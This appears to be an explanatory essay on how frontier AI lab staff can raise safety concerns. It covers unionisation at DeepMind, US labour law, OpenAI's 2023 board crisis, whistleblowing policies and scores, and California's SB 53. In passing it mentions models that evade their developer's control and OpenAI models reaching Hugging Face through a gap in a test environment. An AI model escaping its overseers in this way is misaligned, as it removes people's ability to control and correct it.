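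Rockstar Games' UK staff rejected a union in November on a turnout of 93.2 per cent, according to Inquisitr's *Rockstar Games' U.K. staff vote 75.3% against union recognition* (2026). Rockstar makes video games and was launching its biggest title during the ballot, so its staff may not be much of a guide to DeepMind's. Still, its union members had also campaigned hard and were heavily outvoted.

After a union wins the ballot, the two sides must still agree how they will bargain, or the Central Arbitration Committee (CAC) decides for them. The CWU applied for recognition for software engineers at the defence company Saab in June 2023 and got a ruling on the bargaining method in December 2024, according to the CAC's *Method Decision* (2024). At that pace, DeepMind staff would start bargaining around June 2028. The Saab case was unusually slow, though, and the CAC says in its 2025–26 annual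 report that it did not have to impose a method on anyone that year.

### What Google would have to discuss

In Britain, compulsory union recognition covers bargaining over only pay, hours and holidays, unless the employer and union agree to add other subjects. British law also has a broader definition of collective bargaining, which includes how an employer allocates work and disciplines staff, but the schedule on compulsory recognition in the *Trade Union and Labour Relations (Consolidation) Act 1992* expressly excludes that definition.

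The DeepMind organisers have four main demands, and none is about pay, hours or holidays. According to Computer Weekly, they want Google to:

- stop the Israeli and US militaries from using its AI;
- restore the pledge on weapons and surveillance;
- create an independent ethics oversight body;
- give each employee the right to refuse projects on moral grounds.

Google could agree to any of these, but the CAC can't make it negotiate about them. According to Steinhorn, the company now argues that staff may not bargain over which contracts and technologies they work on. Google is right about the law on compulsory recognition. It also defends its policy on the merits, saying that it weighs benefits against risks before it signs government contracts, and that AI should not be used for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight.

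A safety researcher in London might have six days to test a model when she believes the job needs six weeks. Her union could insist on talks about her overtime during those six days, but not about extending the testing period.

Recognition would give a union some rights beyond bargaining. Lewis Silkin (2026), a law firm, explains that an employer must give a recognised union the information it needs for bargaining, and that the CAC can order disclosure if the employer withholds it. If the union asks, the employer must also consult it about health and safety and training. These rights would not obviously entitle the union to a model's test results, because the information right is limited to the subjects of bargaining and health and safety consultation is about risks to people at work.

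Of the four demands, the right to refuse projects is probably the easiest for Google to accept. It would protect the employee's conscience, but a colleague could take over the work, so it would slow a dangerous project only if many people refused or the person refusing was very hard to replace. An oversight body could do more for safety if it saw decisions in advance and could delay them. The unions don't specify in their published demands whether it would have either power.

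Unions can also press for things the law doesn't require an employer to discuss. Steinhorn reports that DeepMind worries about losing staff and has made no layoffs in years, so it might make concessions on ethics to avoid a dispute over pay. Campaigners have talked of "research strikes", in which staff would stop doing work likely to improve products such as Gemini. A British strike has legal protection only if it follows a proper ballot and is mainly about employment matters, which include the allocation of work. A strike for the right to refuse projects would probably qualify, but one called purely to end a contract with a foreign army might not.

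Sofia Liguori, a DeepMind researcher who helped to organise the campaign, resigned in October and said staff should have gone on strike this year. She also publicised a clause in DeepMind's contracts that forbids criticism of the company for life. Employees told Steinhorn that the bad publicity had made management more cautious with the union. If so, her resignation may have helped the organisers more than the months of talks did.

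### Prospect and the question of rival unions

On 2 November, ten days before the CAC application, Prospect became the third union to announce an agreement with Google. *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters* (Stan, 2026) reports that Prospect may now meet Google's UK employees in person and online and hold recruitment sessions in the company's offices. A law in force since 30 October gives unions a right of access to workplaces, and employers that keep refusing access risk fines of up to £500,000. Prospect had reached a similar agreement with Meta in September.

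The Google agreement gives Prospect access to staff but no right to bargain. Prospect wants to recruit enough of Google's 7,000 or more UK staff to seek recognition, which it hopes would bring a say over pay, flexible working and how the company rolls out AI. Google said it had made the agreement to comply with the new law and wanted to preserve the "respectful, direct dialogue" it has with employees, partly through its own staff representative groups (Kelly, 2026, *Prospect union secures access agreement with Google in latest big tech win*).

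CWU and Unite have also tried to organise Google's wider UK workforce. Unite's *Campaign for union recognition at Google launched* describes an earlier joint campaign that grew out of the 2023 layoffs and complaints about pay and appraisal. So three unions now have an interest in overlapping groups of staff, and an employer could prefer the one that asks for the least. Employers could once keep a union out by recognising a different one first, but the TUC, the federation all three unions belong to, says the 2025 Act has stopped this.

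Neither Stan nor Kelly reports any sign that Google favours Prospect, and Google had to offer access anyway. The rivalry could still affect the DeepMind organisers, because Prospect could recruit people who want better pay or flexible hours and don't object to military work, and CWU and Unite might then soften their demands to compete. Competition could also help staff, since a union that neglected their ethical concerns would risk losing members to another.

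### Bargaining in the United States

Several leading labs have most of their staff in the United States, where the National Labor Relations Act of 1935 governs unions in private companies. The National Labor Relations Board runs union elections and hears complaints. Steinhorn cites official figures showing that only 3.7 per cent of people in computer and mathematical jobs belong to a union.

Under American law, a union that wins majority support in a bargaining unit becomes its exclusive representative. It bargains for everyone in the unit, including those who voted against it, and the employer may not make separate deals with other groups. In *Emporium Capwell* (1975), the Supreme Court applied this rule to store employees who thought their union was too slow in fighting racial discrimination. They picketed the store to make it deal with them directly, and the store fired them. The Court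 held that the law did not protect them from being fired.

A researcher who tests models for dangerous capabilities at a San Francisco lab might think the next release should wait. If her colleagues elect a union that cares mostly about pay, she can still raise the problem with her manager, but she and the other safety researchers can't bargain as a separate group. They may have some protection when the unit is formed, because the Board can't put professionals, defined as people whose work requires advanced specialised study, in a unit with other staff unless most of the professionals vote for it. But other researchers would probably count as professionals too, and could easily outnumber the safety team.

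A researcher at an AI lab may not be able to join a bargaining unit. The National Labor Relations Act excludes supervisors, who use independent judgement to hire, discipline, assign or responsibly direct others for the employer. A team lead who decides what two junior researchers work on might qualify, whatever her title. The Supreme Court has also excluded managerial employees, who make company policy or use their own discretion to put it into effect. In *Yeshiva* (1980), it held that a university's professors were managerial employees because they in effect decided what to teach, whom to admit and how to grade.

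Under the managerial exclusion, the more influence a lab gives its safety staff over releases, the weaker their claim to union rights. A researcher who only runs tests and reports results is probably an ordinary professional, and under the *Yeshiva* ruling, using expert judgement on an assigned project doesn't make someone a manager. But if the lab normally follows her recommendations to hold models back, it can argue that she helps make policy and so is a manager.

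If a lab employee is in a recognised bargaining unit, the employer must bargain over "wages, hours, and other terms and conditions of employment". The leading case on business decisions is *First National Maintenance* (1981). A company that cleaned nursing homes in New York dropped a client after a fee dispute and dismissed the 35 employees who worked there. Their union demanded talks. The Supreme Court held that the company did not have to bargain over its decision to end the contract, but did have to bargain over the effects on staff.

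The Court sorted decisions by how directly they affect employment. Employers must bargain about matters such as work rules and the order of layoffs. They need not bargain about choices that affect jobs only indirectly, which in the Court's examples include advertising, finance and "product type and design". When a decision costs jobs directly but is really about the direction of the business, an employer must bargain only if the benefit to labour relations outweighs the burden on the business. A decision to release a model looks very much like a choice about a product.

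American law still gives staff somewhat more to bargain about than compulsory recognition does in Britain:

| Subject | Britain, compulsory recognition | United States, majority union |
|---|---|---|
| Overtime during safety testing | Employer must negotiate | Employer must negotiate |
| Discipline of staff who raise concerns | Only if the employer agrees | Employer must negotiate |
| Right to refuse a project | Only if the employer agrees | Employer must probably negotiate, since this concerns work assignments |
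| Ethics body with power over contracts | Only if the employer agrees | Probably only if the employer agrees |
| Whether to release a model or sell it to an army | Only if the employer agrees | Only if the employer agrees, apart from effects on staff |

An American union may raise the subjects in the last two rows, but it can't hold up an agreement on pay until the employer accepts its demands on them. An employer doesn't have to agree to a union's proposals, even on subjects it must bargain over.

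The National Labor Relations Act also protects employees without a union when they act together for "mutual aid or protection". In *Eastex* (1978) the Supreme Court accepted that this can include political appeals that bear on their interests as employees, but warned that the link to those interests can become too weak for the Act to apply. Attacks on the employer's product are especially risky. In *Jefferson Standard* (1953) technicians in a pay dispute with a television station handed out leaflets that criticised its programmes and did not mention the dispute. The Court held that the station could fire them for disloyalty.

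If the San Francisco researcher and three colleagues publish a statement that the new model is dangerous, they are in much the same position as the technicians. They would be safer if they clearly tied their protest to a working condition, such as a rule that punishes testers who report bad results. They would probably lose all protection if they refused only the tasks they object to while drawing full pay, so a DeepMind-style research strike would be risky in California. Google fired US employees in 2024 after sit-ins over Project Nimbus, its cloud contract with the Israeli government, as HR NEWS's *The DeepMind Engineer Who Quit Over Gaza* recounts. Protesters in that dispute occupied offices, which complicates any comparison with a written statement.

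If an American lab wants to offer its staff something like a works council instead, it runs into a rule from the 1930s, when companies set up unions they controlled to keep independent ones out. An employer may not dominate or finance a "labor organization", which the Act defines broadly enough to include any staff committee that deals with management about pay, grievances or conditions of work. In 1989 Electromation, a maker of electrical parts in Indiana, set up committees of staff and managers to discuss matters such as absenteeism, smoking and pay scales. Management chose each committee's topics and size. The Board ruled the committees illegal in 1992, and a year later it also ruled against safety committees at a DuPont chemical plant.

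The rule doesn't bar every staff committee at an AI lab. One that only discussed whether a model could help someone build a weapon would be dealing with risks to the public, which are arguably not conditions of work. If it also asked management for longer testing schedules or better treatment of staff who object to releases, it would come much closer to breaking the rule. A committee that can make decisions may be legally safer than one that can only make proposals. In *Crown Cork & Seal* (2001) the Board allowed staff committees at a can factory because management had delegated decisions to them, so they weren't negotiating with management. To stay within the law, a lab could give its safety committee authority over releases, but the staff on it might then count as managers and lose their union rights.

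### Can staff with equity speak for the public?

Many AI researchers own shares in their employer, or rights that work like shares, so a successful release can make them rich. The objection to giving them formal power over safety is that they may use it to protect their own wealth, while the people who would suffer from an accident have no vote.

Critics have most reason to cite the revolt at OpenAI in November 2023. A nonprofit board then controlled OpenAI, with a duty to humanity and not to investors. On 17 November the board removed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying only that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Within days more than 700 of about 770 employees had signed a letter saying they might leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs, unless the board reinstated Altman and resigned. Altman was back within a week, and three of the four directors who had voted against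 him left the board.

The most effective collective action by staff at any AI lab helped to defeat OpenAI's board, whose job was to put the public first. Staff had a lot of money at stake, because investors were about to buy employees' shares at a price that valued OpenAI at roughly $86 billion, and the board's removal of Altman put the sale in doubt.

It is hard to tell how much of this was about equity, because more than nine in ten employees signed, leaving hardly anyone to compare them with. The board had given staff no detailed reasons for removing Altman, and many of them liked him or feared for their jobs. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, said in a 2024 interview that staff had been led to believe the company would collapse unless Altman returned at once, and that some feared retaliation if they did not support him. They might well have signed even if they had owned no shares.

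The revolt is also a poor argument against formal channels, because OpenAI's staff didn't have one. They won by threatening to leave, which they could have done under any system of representation. A staff council might have helped the board if its members had been able to hear the reasons for the dismissal in confidence and tell colleagues whether those reasons were serious.

Staff's financial stake is also not a reason to leave decisions with executives and investors, who often have much more money at stake than a typical researcher. The DeepMind campaign shows that employees of a rich technology company will sometimes ask it to turn down business, though this costs them little personally because one military contract hardly affects Alphabet's share price. Staff at a lab whose value depends on its next model would be giving up much more.

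Staff who own shares in a lab therefore have a conflict of interest, which is probably worst when a share sale is close. It matters most when staff vote on whether to go ahead with a release, and less when an employee passes on test results, because others can check them. A lab could allow for this by giving a staff body the power to delay a release but not to speed one up. That would still leave the public without a representative, and it would not have changed much at OpenAI in November 2023, when the dispute was over who should run the company.

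## Internal channels for reporting safety concerns

A union or staff council speaks for a group, but when a safety test goes wrong, usually only one or two people have the evidence at first. Suppose an OpenAI engineer discovers that colleagues measured a new model's hacking ability with the wrong settings, so the results make it look less dangerous than it is. The launch is nine days away, and her manager thinks the mistake is too small to matter. She has no union, but she can use the company's internal reporting channel.

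OpenAI's channel is the best documented at any frontier lab. The company's 13-page Raising Concerns Policy of 12 January (OpenAI, 2026) sets out who may report a problem, whom they may tell and what OpenAI will do about it. The *AI Safety Index* (Future of Life Institute, 2026), in which a nonprofit grades AI companies on safety, still used that version in July.

### How OpenAI handles a report

OpenAI's policy covers employees, interns, contractors and anyone else who provides services to the company, so an outside tester under contract should qualify. It mentions former employees only in an appendix on EU law, although the 2024 "right to warn" letter called for a process open to them too. OpenAI wants contractors to raise concerns with their own employer first, unless the problem involves OpenAI employees or is an emergency.

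OpenAI sorts reports into two tracks, and the engineer's prospects depend heavily on which one her report goes to. Compliance, the team that checks whether the company follows the law and its own rules, has the central role in both.

| | Misconduct | AI safety concern |
|---|---|---|
| Examples | Fraud, harassment, leaks to the media, intentional breaches of AI safety policies | Noncompliance with the Preparedness Framework, gaps in testing, weak safeguards |
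| Where to take it | A manager, Compliance, HR, Legal, Security or the anonymous Integrity Line | Ordinary working discussions, but Compliance or the Integrity Line at any time |
| Who looks into it | An investigation team without a conflict of interest | Compliance, with experts on the subject |
| What they try to establish | Whether someone broke a law or policy | Whether the right people are deciding on sufficient information |
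| Deadlines | Acknowledgement within 2 business days, an update within 30 days | None given |
| What the reporter hears | The outcome, as far as privacy and the law allow | That the review has finished |

The Preparedness Framework is OpenAI's set of rules for testing and containing dangerous models. Failing to comply with it counts as a safety concern, but deliberately breaking an AI safety policy counts as misconduct. The engineer knows the settings were wrong, but she probably doesn't know whether anyone chose them deliberately. That determines whether her report gets a formal investigation with deadlines or a looser review without them.

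If she wants to stay anonymous, she can use the Integrity Line, which OpenAI has run around the clock since April 2024 (OpenAI, 2026). The company promises that it can't see data that would identify her, and it can send her questions through the line without learning her name. But if only four people had seen the test settings, the company could tell from her message that one of them wrote it. Her manager could guess that it was her, since she has already raised the problem with him. OpenAI encourages staff to discuss safety concerns through normal channels before escalating them, and anyone who follows that advice gives up much of the benefit of anonymity.

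Compliance then reviews the concern with experts. OpenAI states that the review is meant to find out whether the right decision makers have enough information, and that it is not a formal investigation. That suits the engineer's case, because the executives who approved the launch relied on a bad test result. If they had known about the mistake and gone ahead anyway, the review would do little for her, because Compliance could conclude that the right people had made a business decision and close the matter.

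There is a reasonable case for limiting the review in this way. Compliance staff aren't qualified to overrule researchers on how dangerous a model is, and a lab where any objection reopened any decision would struggle to finish anything. But the limit makes the channel much more effective when leaders don't know about a risk than when they know and recklessly go ahead anyway.

The experts may also lack independence, since the people who understand hacking tests best may be the ones who ran this test, or their friends. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that helps AI staff raise concerns, could not tell from the policy whether the experts would come from inside or outside the company. OpenAI has told the Future of Life Institute that the people who handle reports can consult the company's own AI specialists confidentially and can hire outsiders without management's approval,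 but the policy doesn't require either.

For the engineer, the biggest weakness is that the process may be too slow. Even the misconduct track allows 30 days for an update, and her model launches in nine days. OpenAI does not promise to delay a launch while Compliance looks into a concern about it.

### Escalation and retaliation

If Compliance thinks a safety concern is serious enough, it may refer the concern to senior leaders, the board's safety committee, or the Safety Advisory Group, an internal body whose advice the leadership can override. The engineer can't use this procedure to send her concern to any of them directly, and she has no right of appeal if Compliance decides to go no further. On the misconduct track, the investigator discusses the findings with HR and then agrees the outcome with "the appropriate manager". OpenAI may tell the board's Audit Committee about serious cases,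 but it doesn't commit to doing so.

AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) nevertheless rates the policy as the most comprehensive at any frontier lab. AIWI had sent OpenAI 13 recommendations on the three-page 2024 version and found that the new one met eight of them at least partly. OpenAI said it had started the revision before it received the recommendations. According to AIWI, the policy still lacks, among other things, an appeal, a separate route for complaints about senior leaders, and the monthly updates that California law now requires for some safety reports.

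OpenAI forbids retaliation, including subtle forms such as isolation, and threatens offenders with dismissal. In certain cases, the company may contact the person who made the report 30 to 45 days after the case closes to ask about reprisals. Its examples of such cases are retaliation, discrimination, harassment and a hostile workplace, so an engineer who reports a safety concern can't count on being contacted. AIWI doubts that these promises give staff any protection they could enforce in court beyond what the law already provides, because American technology companies usually reserve the right to dismiss people at will.

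Outsiders can rarely tell retaliation from ordinary discipline, as when OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October for allegedly mishandling sensitive information. The Raising Concerns Policy lists mishandling restricted data and leaking to the media as misconduct, and the security staff who investigate such cases are among those who handle reports. An employee who reports an alarming document has to trust that the people who receive it won't investigate her for misconduct.

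Statistics on retaliation can make internal channels look more dangerous than they are. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) reports that 95 per cent of retaliation cases documented by the SEC, the US financial regulator, involved people who had first reported internally. But most whistleblowers start internally, including 75 per cent of those in the SEC's successful cases in 2021. If both figures described the same group, people who reported internally first would be about six times as likely to suffer retaliation as those who didn't (95/75 divided by 5/25). However, the figures come from different groups, and employers are unlikely to retaliate over reports they don't know about. The figures are a good reason to get legal advice before reporting, as AIWI recommends, but they don't show that internal channels cause retaliation.

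### What the other labs disclose

Anthropic has published a policy for one kind of complaint, breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), its own rules for dangerous models. AIWI describes the December 2025 version, under which staff could report anonymously through software from NAVEX, which runs hotlines for many employers. The channel also seemed to be open to research partners and organisations that test models. Reports went to the Responsible Scaling Officer, at that time Jared Kaplan, or to Anthropic's president if they were about him.

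That arrangement has an obvious weakness, because the officer responsible for the RSP also receives complaints that the company has broken it. He will understand a technical complaint quickly, which matters a lot nine days before a launch. But he may have approved the decision the complaint is about, and the alternative recipient is another executive.

Anthropic revised the policy in February 2026. The company told the Future of Life Institute that staff now have more ways to report concerns and can ask informally whether something might be a breach. The institute's July index used a version dated 24 March. Anthropic covers other misconduct in a separate, unpublished policy.

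A channel for reporting breaches of the RSP also covers only what the RSP requires. That same February, Anthropic weakened its commitment to pause development, and the institute's reviewers have urged it to reverse the change. An employee who thinks the company should pause therefore has fewer grounds to report a breach, even though the danger she sees may be the same.

Google DeepMind has no public whistleblowing policy of its own. Google's code of conduct names several routes for complaints and forbids retaliation, and it extends both provisions to contractors. In late 2025 Google described much stronger internal rules to the Future of Life Institute. It claimed that the team handling reports includes AI experts, that it acknowledges reports within seven days and gives an outcome within 90, and that staff can go to regulators if it misses those deadlines. These rules would be better than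 anything OpenAI promises for safety concerns, but nobody outside Google can check them. Google also acknowledged that its confidentiality or non-disparagement clauses can restrict public disclosure, which is consistent with the lifetime ban on criticism that Sofia Liguori publicised when she left DeepMind.

Meta does not publish its whistleblower policy but summarises it in a public code of conduct. It told the institute in 2026 that it was developing an additional procedure for reporting breaches of its AI safety framework and catastrophic risks. Staff would be able to report anonymously, and every report would go to the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk, who may be responsible for the decision at issue. Meta's treatment of former staff won't encourage anyone to use the procedure. Under an arbitration ruling, Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former Facebook policy director,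 faces a $50,000 penalty each time she breaks a ban on disparaging the company or promoting her memoir.

xAI has published no policy. Its answers to the institute in 2025 described an explicit right to report violations of law and regulation, but not breaches of its safety framework or other dangers. An xAI engineer who found a badly configured test could therefore be sure of using the channel only if the mistake was illegal. xAI accepted anonymous reports but specified no technical measures to protect the sender's identity.

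Since July 2025, AIWI has campaigned for labs to publish their whistleblowing policies. The campaign has more than 35 signatories, including former AI company employees. Its launch appeal, *Call on AI Companies Publish Your Whistleblowing Policies*, argues that most employees will try internal channels first, so everyone is worse off when those channels fail. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* reports that one AI company, which AIWI would not name, responded to the campaign with a cease-and-desist letter. Neither Meta nor Alphabet replied when Transformer asked whether they would publish their policies.

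OpenAI published its policy in October 2024, after a scandal over its exit agreements, and Anthropic published its own five months into the campaign. The campaign may have contributed, but Anthropic also had reason to present itself as the more open company. According to The Information, OpenAI, Anthropic and other labs have lobbied against laws with whistleblower protections, arguing that these laws could expose trade secrets.

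Publishing a policy lets employees see what a company has promised before they need it. But a good policy can still describe a channel that nobody uses or trusts, so AIWI distinguishes publishing the policy (Level 1) from publishing results (Level 2). No frontier lab has reached Level 2.

### The Future of Life Institute's scores

The institute scores each company's policy on 29 items, from 0 to 10. They fall into five groups:

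- reporting routes, and who may use them;
- protection of the reporter;
- the conduct of investigations;
- checks on how well the system works;
- provisions specific to AI safety.

The institute took most of the items from international standards and the EU's whistleblowing directive. It scores an item 0 when it finds no information, so a secretive company with a good system can score as badly as a company with no system. The overall score appears to be the average of the five group averages.

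| Company | Late 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 4.7 | 5.7 |
| Google DeepMind | 4.9 | 5.6 |
| OpenAI | 4.8 | 5.4 |
| Meta | 2.2 | 4.7 |
| xAI | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Alibaba | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Mistral | Not scored | 0.5 |
| DeepSeek and Z.ai | 0 | 0 |

The Future of Life Institute's earlier *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (July 2025) gave mostly zeros for deadlines, appeals and well-resourced investigators. OpenAI has since gone from 0 to 10 on both acknowledging reports and giving feedback in time, and Anthropic has done the same on making its policy accessible. On the fourth group, checks on the system itself, every company still scores 0 except Meta, which gets 2 because it trains its staff.

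Meta's overall score more than doubled, largely because it answered the Future of Life Institute's questionnaire this time. It gained most on AI-specific provisions, rising from 0 to 8, probably partly because of the procedure it was still developing. The institute warns that Meta's reasonable score for its policy is hard to reconcile with its enforcement of a non-disparagement agreement.

The scores depend on companies' answers in ways that can penalise openness. In late 2025 the Future of Life Institute gave Anthropic, OpenAI and Google 10 each for protecting staff who go to the media as a last resort. All three had told it that they broadly protected disclosure to outsiders. Anthropic then published its RSP policy and fell to 0, while OpenAI issued the new version of its policy and fell to 5. Google published nothing and kept its 10. The first two scores most likely fell because the institute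 could compare those companies' claims with their published policies.

Some of OpenAI's scores for 2026 don't match its policy. It got 0 for anonymous two-way communication, although the policy describes it and the institute had given OpenAI 10 for it a few months before. It also got 10 for a separate channel for complaints about senior executives. OpenAI had told the institute that staff can report to a board member or committee, but the published policy doesn't mention this, and AIWI counts the channel as missing. Correcting the first score would raise OpenAI's average to about 5.6, and correcting both would leave it at 5.4. The full marks for prompt replies are also generous, because OpenAI sets deadlines only in the policy's section on misconduct.

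With errors this large, the ranking of the top three companies means very little. The scores do separate labs that have described a working procedure from labs that have described almost nothing. The item-by-item comparison is more informative than the totals.

### Lawyers, auditors and who should receive a complaint

Under OpenAI's 2024 policy, reports went through the legal department. Transformer objected that the same team would have to defend the company if the dispute ended in court. Company lawyers represent the company, so what an employee tells them may later help them argue that her dismissal was fair. They can also try to keep their findings from her under attorney-client privilege, which protects confidential legal advice from disclosure. AIWI quotes a National Whistleblower Center warning that company lawyers have no obligation to pass complaints on to the government.

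The conflict is only partial. Lawyers can order staff to preserve evidence, and good lawyers will want to fix a problem before it leads to a lawsuit. But their incentive is to reduce the company's legal risk, and a badly tested model may be very dangerous without exposing the company to much liability.

OpenAI's 2026 policy moved the central role to Compliance, though people can still report misconduct to Legal. AIWI welcomed the change but couldn't tell how independent Compliance is of the legal department and executives. It also noted that OpenAI hasn't ruled out claiming privilege over its discussions of a report.

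Jonas Schuett, an AI governance researcher, proposed a different recipient for concerns, the internal audit team, in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023). Internal auditors are employees who check whether a company's risk management works. They report to the board, usually through its audit committee, and are organisationally independent of senior management. Schuett uses a standard scheme with three lines of defence, in which the teams that build a lab's models would form the first line, risk and compliance specialists the second and internal audit the third. He argues that auditors could find safety practices that don't work, give the board a more accurate picture of risk and serve as a contact point for whistleblowers.

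The auditors would have no part in the launch decision, and they could take the engineer's report to the board without asking the executives who made that decision. They would also be well placed to notice a pattern, for example if hers was the third test in a year with settings that made the model look better than it was. There is a precedent in finance, where audit committees of listed American companies must have a procedure for anonymous complaints about accounting.

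However, auditors are still employees, and a board that doesn't want bad news can ignore them or cut their budget. Many come from accounting and would need machine-learning specialists to tell them whether the wrong settings mattered, which brings back the problem of finding experts who didn't run the test. They also normally plan their reviews on a fixed schedule rather than around a launch date. If they run the hotline, someone else has to audit it.

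On balance, Schuett's proposal is better than leaving complaints with lawyers, especially when a report concerns senior executives or a breach of the lab's own rules. It helps less when everyone followed the rules and the person reporting thinks the model is too dangerous, because an auditor would have no failed control to find. A lab could get much of the benefit with little extra work by sending auditors a copy of every safety report and letting them take any report to the board.

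### What hotline statistics can show

Managers may see a rise in reports as a sign that something is going wrong, and be tempted to discourage reporting. Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch tested that assumption in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (2020). They obtained data from NAVEX, whose software Anthropic uses, on more than a million internal reports at roughly a thousand listed American companies. They compared how heavily each firm's staff used the system with the lawsuits and government fines the firm later faced, allowing for other differences between firms.

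Firms with more internal reports had fewer legal problems afterwards. In a 2018 summary for *Harvard Business Review*, Stubben and Welch reported that a one-standard-deviation increase in use of internal reporting channels, roughly the gap between an average firm and a fairly active one, was associated with 6.9 per cent fewer pending lawsuits and 20.4 per cent less paid in settlements over three years.

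This is less strange than it looks, because the number of reports depends on two things:

reports = problems × share of problems that staff report

A firm with fewer problems can receive more reports. If staff at one firm report a fifth of its 50 problems, and staff at another report four-fifths of its 20, the first firm receives 10 reports and the second 16. The second firm's managers also hear about most of its problems early enough to act on them.

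The study can't prove that the reports prevented the lawsuits. Honest, competent managers may both attract reports and avoid legal trouble, in which case a new hotline at a badly run firm would change little. But the result does show that a high number of reports is poor evidence of a bad company, and a lab shouldn't treat a lack of hotline reports as proof that its models are safe.

The study applies better to the engineer's problem than to many other disputes about AI risk. An investigator can find out whether her colleagues used the wrong settings, much as they could find out whether an expense claim was false. But an investigation can't settle who is right when two researchers accept the same test results and disagree about whether the model is safe to release. Several reports about one release may also express the same worry, so counting them as separate problems would be misleading.

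Lawsuits and fines are also a poor measure of what AI safety staff fear most. A lab could take a serious risk of catastrophe for years without being sued for it, and would look successful on Stubben and Welch's measures until the catastrophe happened.

No comparable study of AI labs is possible yet. All nine companies in the July 2026 index scored 0 for tracking how well their channels work. The Future of Life Institute points out that Microsoft, Volkswagen and Siemens publish yearly figures on whistleblowing. Among the labs, Anthropic has come closest. It has made a general commitment to monitor its RSP channel, and it provided some informal information on the channel's use in a review with METR, an organisation that tests AI models. The most useful figures on safety concerns would be how many arrived before a launch, how many got an answer in time and how many led the lab to repeat a test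 or change its plans.

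## Legal protection for reporting outside the company

The engineer who found the wrong test settings reports them to OpenAI's Compliance team, hears nothing for a week and thinks about telling the government before the launch. If OpenAI dismissed her for that, she could win in court only by passing a series of tests:

- The law must cover people in her position.
- She must have had good reason to believe what she reported, and it must be a kind of danger or wrongdoing that the law recognises.
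- She must have told someone on the law's list of recipients.
- The company must have punished her because of the report.
- The court must be able to give her something worth having, such as her job back.

She will usually lose if she fails any one of them. She also has to guess most of the answers in advance, with two days to go.

### California's SB 53

For labs in San Francisco, the main law is the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. It applies to companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It gives special protection to a "covered employee", meaning one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". Such incidents include a death or injury after a developer loses control of a model.

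The engineer qualifies if her job includes testing models for risk, but probably not if she builds products and came across the settings by accident. The definition leaves out contractors and doesn't mention former employees such as Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI when he went public. Concentrating on risk staff makes some sense, since they are the most likely to have evidence of a catastrophe. But an infrastructure engineer might have been the first to notice a hole in the test environment from which OpenAI's models reached Hugging Face. The restriction may spread, because an Illinois Senate amendment uses almost the same definition.

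The engineer doesn't have to be right. She needs "reasonable cause to believe" that her information shows one of two things. The first is a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, which SB 53 defines narrowly. There must be a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do at least one of the following:

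- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

SB 53 gives no figure for how likely the harm has to be. A 1 per cent chance of 10,000 deaths means 100 deaths on average, twice the threshold, but a court might decide that 1 per cent was too small to be "material". The law's definition of catastrophic risk also excludes lawful activity of the federal government, so staff who object to a lawful military contract can't call it one.

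She can also report a breach of SB 53's transparency rules. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days and must not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and comply with it.

SB 53 protects a covered employee who reports to California's Attorney General, a federal authority, someone with authority over her, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem. It does not protect reports to journalists or outside evaluators. The law also requires the state's Office of Emergency Services to accept incident reports from the public, but does not list that office among the recipients covered by this protection.

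The Attorney General doesn't have to investigate or answer her report. He may pass it to the governor, state lawmakers or federal officials, and from 2027 he must publish an anonymised annual summary of the reports he has reviewed. He can sue a large developer for up to $1 million per breach of the transparency rules. SB 53 doesn't let him stop a launch, so the badly tested model could still be released on schedule even if the law fully protects the engineer.

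If OpenAI punished her, she would have to show that her report was more likely than not a contributing factor. OpenAI would then have to show that it would have done the same for legitimate, independent reasons, and it would need clear and convincing evidence, which is a much higher standard. This could matter to the three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in October. If any of them had made a protected report and could show that it contributed to the dismissal, OpenAI would have to prove that it would have dismissed them anyway over their handling of sensitive information.

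Generous rules of proof don't help someone whose complaint the law doesn't cover. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising child-safety concerns. OpenAI said that her objections were unrelated to the firing and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male colleague, which she denies. Child-safety concerns are hard to fit into SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk, so she might never have had the chance to argue about the company's motive.

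The most useful remedy in SB 53 is a court order to stop retaliating, because a judge can issue it while the case is still going on. In deciding whether to issue it, the judge must consider whether the retaliation would frighten other covered employees into silence. The order stays in force during an appeal. An employee who wins can also recover her legal fees. SB 53 sets no damages or fines of its own for retaliation, but employees can still use remedies in other California laws.

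SB 53 also requires large developers to run an internal process through which covered employees can report anonymously if they believe in good faith that there is a danger or a breach. The company must update the employee who reported every month on its investigation and what it has done. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with officers and directors, except those accused in the report. Luskin (2025) criticises the law in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* but credits it with recognising that staff need a secure channel.

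The quarterly rule improves on OpenAI's policy, under which Compliance decides whether a safety concern reaches the board, but it is still slow. The engineer's first update could arrive three weeks after the launch, and the directors might not hear about the settings for three months.

### A danger that breaks no law

Staff outside SB 53's narrow class can rely on an older California statute, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for lab staff, explains that the statute protects every employee in the state who reports a violation of the law to a government agency, a supervisor or a colleague with power to investigate. It covers only reports of violations, but these include breaches of SB 53, such as a large developer's failure to follow its own published framework.

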